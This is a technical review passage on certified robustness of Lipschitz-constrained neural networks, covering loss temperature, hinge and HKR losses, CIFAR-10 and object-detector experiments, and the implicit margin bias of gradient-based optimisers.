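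A critic's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap (Proposition 3). The proof uses 20 positive examples at 0, 4, 8, …, 76 and 20 negative examples at 3, 7, 11, …, 79. The optimal transport plan moves every positive example 3 to the right, so W = 3, and the critic's score must fall by 3 from 0 to 3, from 4 to 7, and so on. The score can rise by at most 1 between 3 and 4, so it is at least 2 lower at 4 than at 0, at least 2 lower at 8 than at 4, and so on. Because the labels alternate while the score falls from each positive example to the next, no single threshold separates the classes.

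The best any critic can do on these data is 22 of the 40 examples right, or 55%, rather than the 21 (52.5%) that Béthune and colleagues state. Their figure is correct if the score stays level or falls in the gaps between 3 and 4, 7 and 8, and so on, but the score may also rise there. With the steepest allowed rise, the scores at 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8 are 0, −3, −2, −5 and −4. A threshold at −2.5 then gets two positive examples and all 20 negative ones right. The proposition still holds, since with n examples per class the best accuracy is (n + 2)/2n, which approaches 50% as n grows.

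The signed distance function classifies all 40 examples correctly. Its certificates are 1.5 at the two outermost examples and 0.5 at the other 38, for an average of 0.55. The critic gets almost half of the examples wrong, but its average is 1.5 because its large certificates for correct predictions slightly outweigh its large certificates for errors. With the threshold in the middle of its range, the critic's score is 20.5 at the positive example at 0 and −17.5 at the positive example at 76.

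This makes the average a questionable measure of robustness. Suppose one classifier gets ten images right with a radius of 0.3 each, and another gets one right with a radius of 5 and nine wrong with a radius of 0.1. The second is useless but has the higher average, 0.41 against 0.3. Mean certifiable robustness over all examples equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, minus the area under the same curve for certified errors, so all radii count equally, including those far beyond what any attacker would use. For a defender who expects perturbations up to some ε, certified accuracy at ε is more relevant, and Béthune and colleagues use it in their main experiments.

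### Temperature

The temperature τ in cross-entropy connects the two extremes. With u = τ·y·f(x), the loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−u)) = log 2 − u/2 + u²/8 − …

If τ is so small that u is close to zero on all the data, only the first two terms matter, so minimising the loss means maximising the average of y·f(x), as the critic does. If the classes are equally common, the minimum loss is about log 2 − τW/4. If one class is more common, a very small τ produces a network that always predicts that class, for the same reason that −y·f(x) has no minimum.

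To see what happens at larger τ, consider how strongly the loss pulls on each example. The loss falls with the output margin at a rate of

τ / (1 + e^u),

which is τ times the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. Compare an example with a margin of 1 and a slightly misclassified one with a margin of −0.1. At τ = 0.25, the loss pulls only 16% harder on the misclassified example. At τ = 8, it pulls about 2,000 times harder. A low temperature therefore keeps pushing examples that are already far from the boundary, while a high one concentrates on errors and close calls. Béthune and colleagues describe each step of cross-entropy training as a step towards a critic for reweighted data, in which every example counts in proportion to the probability of the wrong class.

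In a toy problem, each class had one large cluster with 90% of its examples and a small one with 10%. At high temperatures the network fitted both clusters. At low temperatures it treated the small ones as noise, much as a soft-margin support vector machine with a small penalty constant may misclassify an outlier to keep a wide margin.

Proposition 2 states that, for every τ, some 1-Lipschitz function minimises the cross-entropy on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Very large scores cannot be optimal, because a 1-Lipschitz function with a very large score somewhere has the same sign everywhere and so gets one class badly wrong. This leaves bounded functions with a common slope limit, and any sequence of these has a convergent subsequence. An unconstrained network has no minimum on separable data, because it can always lower the loss by scaling up its scores.

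The minimum loss is above zero, and it can be high even for a perfect classifier. Suppose a two-class network classifies every image correctly with an output margin of 0.14, which is enough to certify a radius of 36/255. At τ = 1 its loss is 0.625, barely below the 0.693 of a network that outputs zero everywhere. At τ = 8 its loss is 0.28. Béthune and colleagues argue that the default of τ = 1 is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for inaccuracy. The right τ also depends on the units of the input. Storing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes all distances 255 times larger, which has the same effect as multiplying τ by 255.

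### Why a high temperature weakens certificates

A high temperature can make certificates smaller without moving the boundary. Where classes overlap, the cross-entropy is lowest when τ·f(x) equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Once τ is large enough that the log-odds divided by τ has a slope of at most 1, the network can match it exactly, and raising τ further only shrinks f and therefore the certificates.

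For example, if two equally common classes on a line are normally distributed around 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds at x are 2x. The best 1-Lipschitz score is x, the exact distance to the boundary, for τ up to 2, and 2x/τ for larger τ.

| | τ ≤ 2 | τ = 4 | τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | x | x/2 | x/4 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| True robust accuracy at 0.5 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
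| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 69.1% | 50% | 15.9% |

All three classifiers make the same decisions, so the fall in certified accuracy from 69.1% to 15.9% comes entirely from looser certificates. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are accurate, so training with it doesn't push the network to use the full slope when a gentler one already gives the right probabilities.

### The hinge target and the weight α

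In the same example, the score that minimises the hinge loss with target m equals x between −m and m and is constant outside that range. The score's certificates are exact up to a radius of m, and with any m of at least 0.5 it certifies the full 69.1%. The target can therefore be read directly as a distance, unlike τ.

When the target margin m is small, examples stop adding to the hinge loss once they are a short way past the boundary on the correct side. If m is larger than any margin the network reaches, the loss is m − y·f(x) for every example. Minimising it then maximises the average of y·f(x), so a large m has the same effect as a low temperature.

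The HKR loss from the random-label experiment mixes the two objectives explicitly:

−y·f(x) + α·max(0, m − y·f(x)).

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues proposed this loss in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020). It equals the critic's loss at α = 0 and approaches the hinge loss as α grows. Raising an example's margin by one unit lowers its loss by 1 + α if the margin is below the target, and by 1 if it is above. With α = 256, training would let one more example fall short of the target only if the margins of examples above the target grew by a total of at least 257 times the shortfall.

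In the 20-point counterexample with m = 0.5, the signed distance function has an average HKR loss of −0.55 at every α, because no example falls short of the target. The critic with rising gaps has a loss of −1.5 + 4.5α. This is lower at α = 0 but higher once α exceeds about 0.21, so even a small weight on the hinge term can outweigh the critic's larger average certificate. The loss needs a limit on the slope, because an unconstrained network could lower −y·f(x) without bound by scaling up its scores.

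When there are more than two classes, Béthune and colleagues replace y·f(x) with the multi-class output margin. They report higher robust accuracy and faster training than with a separate two-class problem for each class.

### What temperature did on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes, using six temperatures and no data augmentation (extra training images made by altering existing ones). They measured clean accuracy, as well as certified accuracy and accuracy under a gradient attack at the same Euclidean radii. The table gives their results in per cent for the full training set, with the radii in units of 1/255.

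| τ | Clean | Certified, 36 | Attacked, 36 | Certified, 72 | Certified, 108 | Attacked, 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

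Lowering τ from 8 to 2 reduces clean accuracy by 6 points and raises certified accuracy at 36/255 by 14 points, but raises accuracy under attack by only one point. The gap between attacked and certified accuracy shrinks from 22 points to 9. Most of the gain in certified accuracy therefore comes from tighter certificates rather than from a network that is harder to fool. A stronger attack might have fooled the τ = 8 network more often, so some of the 22-point gap could come from a weak attack rather than loose certificates.

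The step from τ = 8 to τ = 4 fits the example with overlapping classes. Clean accuracy barely changes, but the certificates grow a lot. If halving τ exactly doubled every certificate, certified accuracy at 72/255 for τ = 4 would equal that at 36/255 for τ = 8. The actual figures are 25.5% and 30.8%, so the certificates grow by somewhat less than a factor of two.

At the low end of the τ range, the network loses accuracy without becoming more robust. Lowering τ from 2 to 0.25 reduces clean accuracy by 16 points, certified accuracy at 36/255 by 8 points and accuracy under attack by 14 points. The certificates become very tight, with a gap of only 2.5 points, but the network makes too many errors for this to help. A low τ does help at large radii, and certified accuracy at 108/255 is highest at τ = 0.5. Lowering τ further to 0.25 gives worse results in every column.

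The most robust temperature therefore depends on the perturbation radius and on whether robustness is certified or measured under attack. The best τ for certified accuracy is 2 at a radius of 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. Under attack, the best values are higher: 4 at 36/255 and 2 at 108/255. Béthune and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of about a point could be noise, but the main trends are much larger.

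### Tracing the whole trade-off

In a separate experiment, Béthune and colleagues trained a smaller network of 0.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, this time with data augmentation. They varied τ for cross-entropy, m for the hinge loss, and α for the HKR loss with m fixed at 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 256. Plotting clean accuracy against certified accuracy at 36/255 gave a Pareto front, a curve along which no network is better than another on both measures. Changing each loss parameter moved the network along this front. They conclude that a fair comparison of two architectures needs their whole fronts, because one training run gives only one point, whose position depends on the loss.

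A small 1-Lipschitz network without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout reached 88.2% clean accuracy with a suitable temperature or hinge target. This is good evidence that a slope limit of 1 is compatible with high accuracy, but it does not show how large the certificates are. The 25-point difference from the best network in the table cannot be due to temperature alone, because the two experiments used different architectures, data augmentation and pixel scales.

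Changing the temperature τ during training also moves a network along the front. On FashionMNIST, the researchers trained 12 networks for 200 epochs (passes through the data) at a fixed τ, then gradually doubled or halved it over another 200. Where a network ended up depended only on the final τ. A network that went from τ = 1 to 2 reached 77.5% validation accuracy, one that went from 4 to 2 reached 77.2%, and the two gave the same answer on 93.5% of the validation images. A single run with a changing temperature could therefore replace many separate ones, although networks at high temperatures needed more epochs to catch up.

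The front depends on the network's width as well as the data. In the same set-up, wider networks had both higher accuracy and higher mean certifiable robustness at every temperature schedule, so part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness in a small network comes from a lack of capacity.

### Asking for a specific radius

With several classes, an image counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε if its output margin is at least √2·L·ε. Later losses build this threshold in. Brau and colleagues describe one by Prach and Lampert, who subtract an offset m from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy. In the two-class case, the loss becomes

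log(1 + exp(−τ·(y·f(x) − m))).

(Prach and Lampert divide by the temperature, so their temperature is 1/τ.) The loss now treats an output margin of m the way ordinary cross-entropy treats a tie, so the correct class's score must exceed the others by m before the gradient weakens. A typical choice is m = √2·L·ε, or about 0.2 for a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255. As τ grows, this loss divided by τ approaches the hinge loss with target m. The offset therefore sets the target distance from the boundary, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between examples on either side of that target.

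Two other losses adjust which examples receive the pressure:

- *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest rival score plus √2·L·ε, so the network certifies an image exactly when the extra class loses.
- A later method, EMMA, sets the offset separately for each rival class, so that it demands a large margin mainly against the closest competitor.

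Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss, used to train BRONet, reduces the pressure on examples whose margin is already well above the target, whereas the critic's loss puts equal pressure on every example, however large its margin. Brau and colleagues describe reducing this pressure as a way to avoid using a network's limited capacity on images it would certify anyway. This makes sense for a defender with a known ε, but it gives up certificates at larger radii.

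### Letting calibration choose the constant

All these losses leave someone to choose τ or L. LiST, a training method that Chiron and colleagues published in July 2026, chooses L automatically by calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images where it reports 80% confidence. Temperature scaling corrects the confidence after training by dividing the scores by a constant T. LiST uses T to adjust the slope limit during training instead:

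- Train for one epoch with the current limit L.
- On a held-out tenth of the training images, find the T that calibrates the network best.
- Replace L by L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and the limit tightens. If it is underconfident, the limit loosens.
- Stop when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, then train for another 100 epochs on all the images with L fixed.

On CIFAR-10, L rose quickly and then fell. Runs that started from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 ended within 3% of each other, and the main result was L = 34.7. Since scaling L has the same effect on cross-entropy as scaling τ, this corresponds to a 1-Lipschitz network with τ = 34.7, far above the default of 1. The best factor for rescaling a 1-Lipschitz network after training was only 1.85, because a network trained with a looser limit learns different features and becomes much more accurate.

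The next table compares LiST with networks trained at a fixed L. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the attack is AutoAttack, a strong, standard combination of attacks. All values are percentages.

| | Clean | Calibration error | Certified at 36/255 | Attacked at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 23.0 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 13.5 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
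| L = 32 | 86.7 | 1.6 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 43.3 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 63.1 | 53.0 |
| Unconstrained | 93.0 | 4.7 | – | 0.3 |

These results repeat both patterns from Béthune and colleagues' experiment. The tightest limit, L = 1, is worse than L = 4 in every column, so it loses accuracy without gaining robustness. A loose limit makes the certificates nearly useless, but the network is still much more robust than an unconstrained one. With L = 128, only 0.8% of images have a certificate of 36/255 (0.14), but the network withstands a strong attack more than three times that size on 32.8% of images, compared with 0.3% for the unconstrained network.

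LiST without an offset does not find a very robust network. Its certified accuracy is 28 points below that of L = 4, and its accuracy under attack is about 9 points lower. The calibration criterion does not include an attacker or a radius, and Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that the point it selects need not maximise certified robustness. The 34.5% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but it is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 25.8% for the same setting and L.

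With an offset of 3, LiST has slightly lower clean accuracy and slightly higher robustness than the L = 4 network. Its calibration error is 1.2%, compared with 13.5% for the L = 4 network, but that network could also be calibrated afterwards without changing its certificates, and the comparison omitted this step. The main benefit of LiST is therefore convenience, since it requires tuning only the offset rather than both the offset and L.

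The chosen L also fell with the amount of training data, from 34.7 with 50,000 images to 15.7 with 10,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. Chiron and colleagues attribute this to a less complex task. Overfitting could also explain it. With unlimited data, a flexible network could match the true log-odds and stay calibrated at any sufficiently large L, so networks with a large L become overconfident because the training set is limited. Chiron and colleagues' proof that a calibrated L exists assumes this overconfidence at large L, underconfidence at small L, and a training result that changes continuously in between. It does not rule out several calibrated values.

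### The same control in object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and assigns a class to each. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built a Lipschitz-constrained version of a popular detector, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD). They constrained the shared layers and the part that assigns classes, but not the part that places the boxes, so LipSSD offers no certificates. The evidence for its robustness comes only from testing it against attacks.

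A second version multiplies the output of each convolution by a factor that depends on its number of inputs and outputs. This improves clean performance but raises the Lipschitz constant. The table shows results under an attack on the box positions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are lower when there are more missed or false detections. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

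| | Standard SSD | LipSSD | Scaled LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object), clean | 78.7 | 56.6 | 65.1 |
| Attacked, size 3 | 2.6 | 33.2 | 16.4 |
| KITTI (road scenes, 3 kinds), clean | 79.8 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Attacked, size 1 | 27.5 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| LARD (runways), clean | 95.1 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Attacked, size 1 | 1.6 | 20.3 | 15.4 |

The drop in clean performance ranges from 22 points on Pascal VOC to almost nothing on LARD. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on varied data such as Pascal VOC. They also could not start from pretrained weights, which are not orthogonal, and this may have lowered the clean scores. The attacks on KITTI and LARD were tiny. A Euclidean change of 1, spread evenly over an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, alters each value by about a seventh of one brightness level. On KITTI, LipSSD kept its advantage under larger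 attacks, scoring 48.9 at size 3 against 7.0 for the standard detector.

Temperature controlled the trade-off here too. Lowering τ in the scaled version on Pascal VOC reduced clean performance and increased robustness to an attack that makes objects vanish. It also increased robustness to the attack on box positions, even though τ appears only in the classification part of the loss. Lébé and colleagues suggest that τ changes the features in the layers shared by both parts of the detector.

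They also combined the scaled version with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Under attacks of size 5 on Pascal VOC, the combination did slightly worse than an adversarially trained standard detector on the two kinds of attack used in training (13.2 versus 16.8, and 31.9 versus 33.3). It did better on all four kinds not used in training, with the largest gain on an attack that changes the labels of objects (53.7 versus 38.4). In this comparison, the constraint lowered the clean score from 64.1 to 61.2.

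## Whether gradient descent maximises the margin by itself

Most networks are trained without any limit on their slope, and their loss doesn't include distance in input space. When many classifiers fit the training set perfectly, gradient descent may still systematically favour some over others, a tendency researchers call implicit bias. For linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, it favours the hard-margin support vector machine. A related theorem holds for many deep networks, but it concerns the output margin relative to the size of the weights, and a network with a large margin in this sense can still be vulnerable to small changes in its input.

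### The slope grows without limit while the boundary settles

A linear score w·x is trained with cross-entropy at τ = 1 on a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). Any weight vector with a positive first entry classifies both correctly. The direction (1, 0) maximises the margin, putting the boundary at a distance of 1 from each point. If training starts at w = (0, 3), the boundary initially runs through both points. Gradient descent never changes the second weight, because both examples lie on the first axis. With a step size of 1 on the summed loss, the first weight is roughly log(2t) after t steps.

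| Steps | Slope ‖w‖ | Angle to the best direction | Distance to the boundary | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 90° | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 11,000 | 10.4 | 17° | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 240 million | 20.2 | 9° | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same thing happens on every linearly separable data set, from any starting point, if the step size is small enough. After t steps the weights equal ŵ·log t plus a remainder, where ŵ solves the hard-margin problem. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of w converges to that of ŵ. In the example, ŵ is (1, 0) and the remainder approaches (log 2, 3).

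This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its output margin grows. Once all the margins are large, only the examples nearest the boundary still contribute significantly, and the weight vector becomes a weighted sum of them, the same form as the support vector machine's solution.

The direction converges very slowly. Its error shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t, so the boundary can still be moving long after the loss is close to zero. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why it can be useful to continue training after the training error reaches zero.

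Their theorem covers scores without an offset b. An extra input that always equals 1 lets gradient descent learn an offset, but the solution then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². With a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 5, the support vector machine puts the boundary at 2, whereas the boundary from gradient descent converges to 1.

Béthune and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same process. They prove in Proposition 5 that, for any sequence of unconstrained networks whose cross-entropy tends to zero on a training set with both labels, the Lipschitz constant tends to infinity, at least one weight matrix grows without limit, and every predicted probability on the training set tends to 0 or 1.

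A short calculation gives the speed. If the average loss over n examples is ℓ, no single example has a loss above nℓ. When nℓ is small, every output margin is therefore at least about log(1/(nℓ)). Two examples with opposite labels at a distance s have scores that differ by at least twice this amount, so

L ≥ 2·log(1/(nℓ)) / s.

For the last row of the table this gives a slope of at least 19.3, and the actual slope is 20.2. In an MNIST experiment by Béthune and colleagues, the spectral norm of a convolutional network's weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. They suggest that vanishing gradients and rounding errors have kept most practitioners from noticing the divergence.

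The two results are compatible because Proposition 5 is about the length of the weight vector and Soudry and colleagues' theorem is about its direction. Only the direction affects the predicted class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the limiting direction is the meaningful thing to study because no finite weights minimise the loss. In the table, the slope rises from 3 to 20 while the output margin divided by the slope rises from 0 to 0.99. A diverging Lipschitz constant therefore does not in itself indicate fragility, but it does make the probabilities useless as a measure of confidence on the training set, because they all approach certainty.

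### A margin relative to the size of the weights

For a deep network, the question is whether the output margin also grows faster than the slope. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, answered a related question, with the norm of the weights in place of the slope. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^k for some fixed k. A ReLU network with k layers has this property if only its first layer has offsets and it has no residual connections. Writing θ for the vector of all the weights, they define the parameter-space margin as

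(smallest output margin on the training set) / ‖θ‖^k.

For a linear score without an offset, this is the margin of the support vector machine. Suppose that at some point in training the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, has three effects:

- The loss tends to zero and ‖θ‖ tends to infinity.
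- A smoothed version of the parameter-space margin never falls, and its difference from the exact one vanishes.
- The direction of θ approaches that of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem: minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

A KKT point is a weight vector that satisfies the constraints and can be written as

θ = Σ λ_i · (gradient of y_i f(x_i) with respect to θ),

where no λ_i is negative and λ_i is zero for every example with an output margin above 1. The examples with an output margin of exactly 1 play the part of support vectors. For a linear score, these conditions identify the largest margin. For a deep network they are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, even for a local one. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, compares this with showing that an algorithm reaches a point of zero gradient without showing that the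 point is a minimum. Gradient flow therefore increases the parameter-space margin, up to the smoothing, but need not make it as large as possible.

For a fully connected ReLU network, raising the parameter-space margin raises a lower bound on the input margin (the distance to the decision boundary), but the bound can be loose. The network's Lipschitz constant L is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, which is at most ‖θ‖^k. The parameter-space margin is therefore at most the output margin divided by L, which is at most the input margin.

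Lyu and Li tested whether longer training makes a network more robust. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and saved it at five points between 38 and 10,000 epochs, all with 100% training accuracy. Over this period the loss fell from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁸⁸², and the output margin divided by the product of the layers' norms grew 21-fold. Under a standard Euclidean attack, the final network was clearly more robust than the first, although on test images their accuracies under attack hardly differed at radii below 0.2. Clean test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%.

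Between epochs 935 and 10,000 the margin grew 2.6-fold, but at some radii the network became only slightly more robust, or no more robust. Lyu and Li suggest that this was because the Lipschitz constant of the normalised network was also changing. The training was also unusual. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent a number as small as 10⁻⁸⁸², so they needed special numerical methods. They also needed a learning rate that grew as the loss fell, because 10,000 epochs at a fixed rate produced a margin less than a sixth as large.

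### When a larger margin brings the boundary closer

An example by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, shows how the parameter-space margin and the distance to the boundary can move in opposite directions. It has d training points, one on each coordinate axis at a distance of √d from the origin, and half of them are positive. Two networks, each with one ReLU neuron per example, give every example an output margin of exactly 1. In both, each neuron's output counts with the sign of its example's label:

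- The offset network's neurons compute ReLU(2x_j/√d − 1), where x_j is the j-th input value.
- The plain network's neurons compute ReLU(x_j/√d).

At a positive example in the offset network, the neurons of the negative examples are off, and each stays off until its own input value exceeds √d/2. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length √d/2. In the plain network, those neurons are exactly at their threshold. Slightly raising the d/2 input values that belong to negative examples switches them all on, and a perturbation of length 1.4 is enough to reduce the score to zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the lengths are 27.7 in the offset network and 1.4 in the plain network.

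The plain network nevertheless has the larger parameter-space margin, because it needs no offsets and can use smaller weights. We can rescale each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length without changing any output. The squared norm of the weights is then about 2d for the offset network and 2√d for the plain one, so the plain network's margin is about √d (55) times larger.

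The global Lipschitz constant also ranks the two networks' robustness in the wrong order. It is 2 for the offset network and 1 for the plain one, so the certified radii are 0.5 and 1. Only the slope near the data explains the difference in robustness. That slope is 0.04 around each example in the offset network and 0.7 in the direction of the attack in the plain network.

These two networks illustrate the conflict, but training need not end at either. For their theorem, Vardi and colleagues consider m training points of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two of them, and let c be the share of the rarer class. They assume that

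m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

so the points must be nearly at right angles and there must be fewer of them than dimensions. They prove that, in a two-layer ReLU network of any width at any KKT point, a single vector z changes the class of every training example. The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Its length is at most of order √(d/m)/c.

For the same data, there is a network with at least m neurons that resists all perturbations up to a fixed fraction of √d. No classifier could resist perturbations of a larger order of magnitude, since no two points are more than 2√d apart. If p stays bounded and m grows in proportion to d, perturbations of constant size can change the trained network's predictions. If the points have random directions and m is about √d/log d, the length of z is d^(1/4) up to a logarithmic factor.

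The proof uses the fact that each neuron's weight vector at a KKT point is a combination of training examples. It follows a positive example as it moves in the direction of −Σ y_i x_i:

- At the start, its output margin is exactly 1, as is that of every other training example.
- The move does not raise the input to any neuron that adds to the score.
- It raises the input to every neuron that subtracts from the score. Some of these are off at first, but their inputs are not far below zero, so a short move brings them all to their threshold.
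- From there, a further move raises their combined output by at least 2, which lowers the score from 1 to −1 or less.

The vector Σ y_i x_i has length about √(md), and the attacker needs only a fraction of order 1/(cm) of it. The attack therefore has length of order √(d/m)/c, which shrinks as the number of examples m grows.

In experiments in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 training points, a perturbation along a single direction still changed the class of every example at or near the smallest output margin, which included at least 92% of the training set. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would generalise to new data, and the attacks were on training examples.

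### Clusters of real classes

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a version for new examples. Their data form clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length √d and are weakly correlated. The training set must be somewhat larger than the number of clusters. If gradient flow brings the average loss below 1/n for n examples, a two-layer ReLU network of any width converges to a solution that classifies new examples well. But perturbations much shorter than √d change its predictions, although another two-layer network would resist perturbations of order √d. These perturbations depend only on the data distribution, so the same ones work on different inputs and separately trained networks.

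The lack of robustness here comes from the training procedure. The classes are far apart, and an accurate and robust network of the same type exists.

The theorem's assumptions are strict for inputs of realistic size. For inputs with 3,072 values, the published condition allows at most nine clusters, even when the clusters have a radius of about 1 and their centres are at right angles and 78 apart. If the clusters' width equals their centres' distance from the origin, the condition fails for any number of clusters at this input size. The theorem is therefore good evidence about a mechanism, but it does not describe networks trained on photographs.

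A different activation can make the same bias helpful. Min and Vidal (2024) and others have studied networks whose activation is a power of the ReLU, and the d points on the coordinate axes show why a power might matter. With ordinary ReLUs, no offsets and d = 3,072, a network with a single shared neuron for each class has a parameter-space margin 39 times larger than a network with one neuron per example, but its boundary is only 1 away from each example.

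If each neuron instead computes ReLU(w·x)³/‖w‖², the cubing makes weak responses negligible, so an attacker gains little by switching on many neurons slightly. Cubing also favours neurons that respond strongly to one example, so the network with one neuron per example now has the larger margin, again by a factor of 39. The distance from each example to its boundary is √(d/2), or 39. This is half the distance between any two examples, so no classifier could do better on all of them. The calculation compares only two networks and does not prove that training finds the better one.

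The structure of the data also matters. Frei and colleagues report several proofs that, on linearly separable data and under further assumptions, two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative values instead of removing them) converge to a linear classifier. A flat boundary halfway between two compact clusters on opposite sides of the origin is close to the best possible, but for the d points on the axes, even the best flat boundary through the origin has a radius of only 1.

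### Each optimiser enlarges a different margin

The results so far assume gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length. Measuring the step in another norm gives a different algorithm. Limiting the largest change to any single weight gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

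*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to all such algorithms. Each one increases a smoothed version of the output margin, measured relative to its own norm of the weights, and converges towards KKT points of the corresponding margin-maximisation problem.

For a linear score, the dual norm relates this result to attacks. The table uses a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1), with no offset. For each algorithm, it shows the direction of w with the largest margin and the distance from either example to the boundary in three norms.

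| | Direction of w | Euclidean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign descent gives the best protection against ℓ1 attacks and the worst against ℓ∞ attacks, even though its steps are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. In a deep network, the norm covers the weights of all the layers together, so it does not translate as simply into distances between inputs.

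Common optimisers are closely related to these algorithms. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam behaves like sign descent while the gradients are much larger than this constant, and like gradient descent once they are much smaller, because the constant then dominates the denominator.

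Tsilivis and colleagues observed this change in two-layer networks trained on a pair of MNIST digits. After fitting the data, Adam first increased the margin that sign descent maximises, then reduced it and slowly increased the Euclidean margin. The second phase appeared only at losses below 10⁻⁷, so typical training would probably stop before reaching it.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding result for Adam without the constant, with the norm being the largest absolute weight. They also proved it for Muon, a newer optimiser that sets all the singular values of each update matrix to 1. Muon's norm is the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The proofs assume a smooth activation such as the squared ReLU, a learning rate that decays fast enough, and weights that converge to a direction with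 a positive margin. In their experiments on MNIST, gradient descent and Muon each reached the largest margin in their own norm. Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) reached the two largest margins relative to the largest absolute weight, and Signum's was larger. Ordinary ReLU networks followed the same pattern, although the theorem does not cover them.

Muon's norm is more closely related to Lipschitz bounds than the other norms are. In a fully connected ReLU network with k layers, L is at most the largest spectral norm of any layer's weight matrix, raised to the power k, so the margin in Muon's norm is a valid certificate. This margin is also at least as large as the parameter-space margin of the same network. But the plain and offset networks show that one network can have a better certificate than another and still have a shorter distance to the boundary. Gronich and Vardi list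 the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

### Training that stops, other architectures and noisy labels

All of these theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training. Gradient descent generally needs a number of steps exponential in 1/γ to bring a linear classifier's direction within a distance γ of the maximum-margin direction. Vardi reports that Shamir partly remedied this by proving that a linear classifier reaches, much earlier, a large enough margin on most of the training set to generalise well. This does not guarantee robustness for the examples that are still close to the boundary.

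The size of the starting weights also affects which solution training reaches in finite time. Vardi describes a family of simple deep linear networks in which training to a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, favours different solutions for large and small starting weights. The theorems about the limit hold for every starting point that reaches a low loss, so they don't capture this difference.

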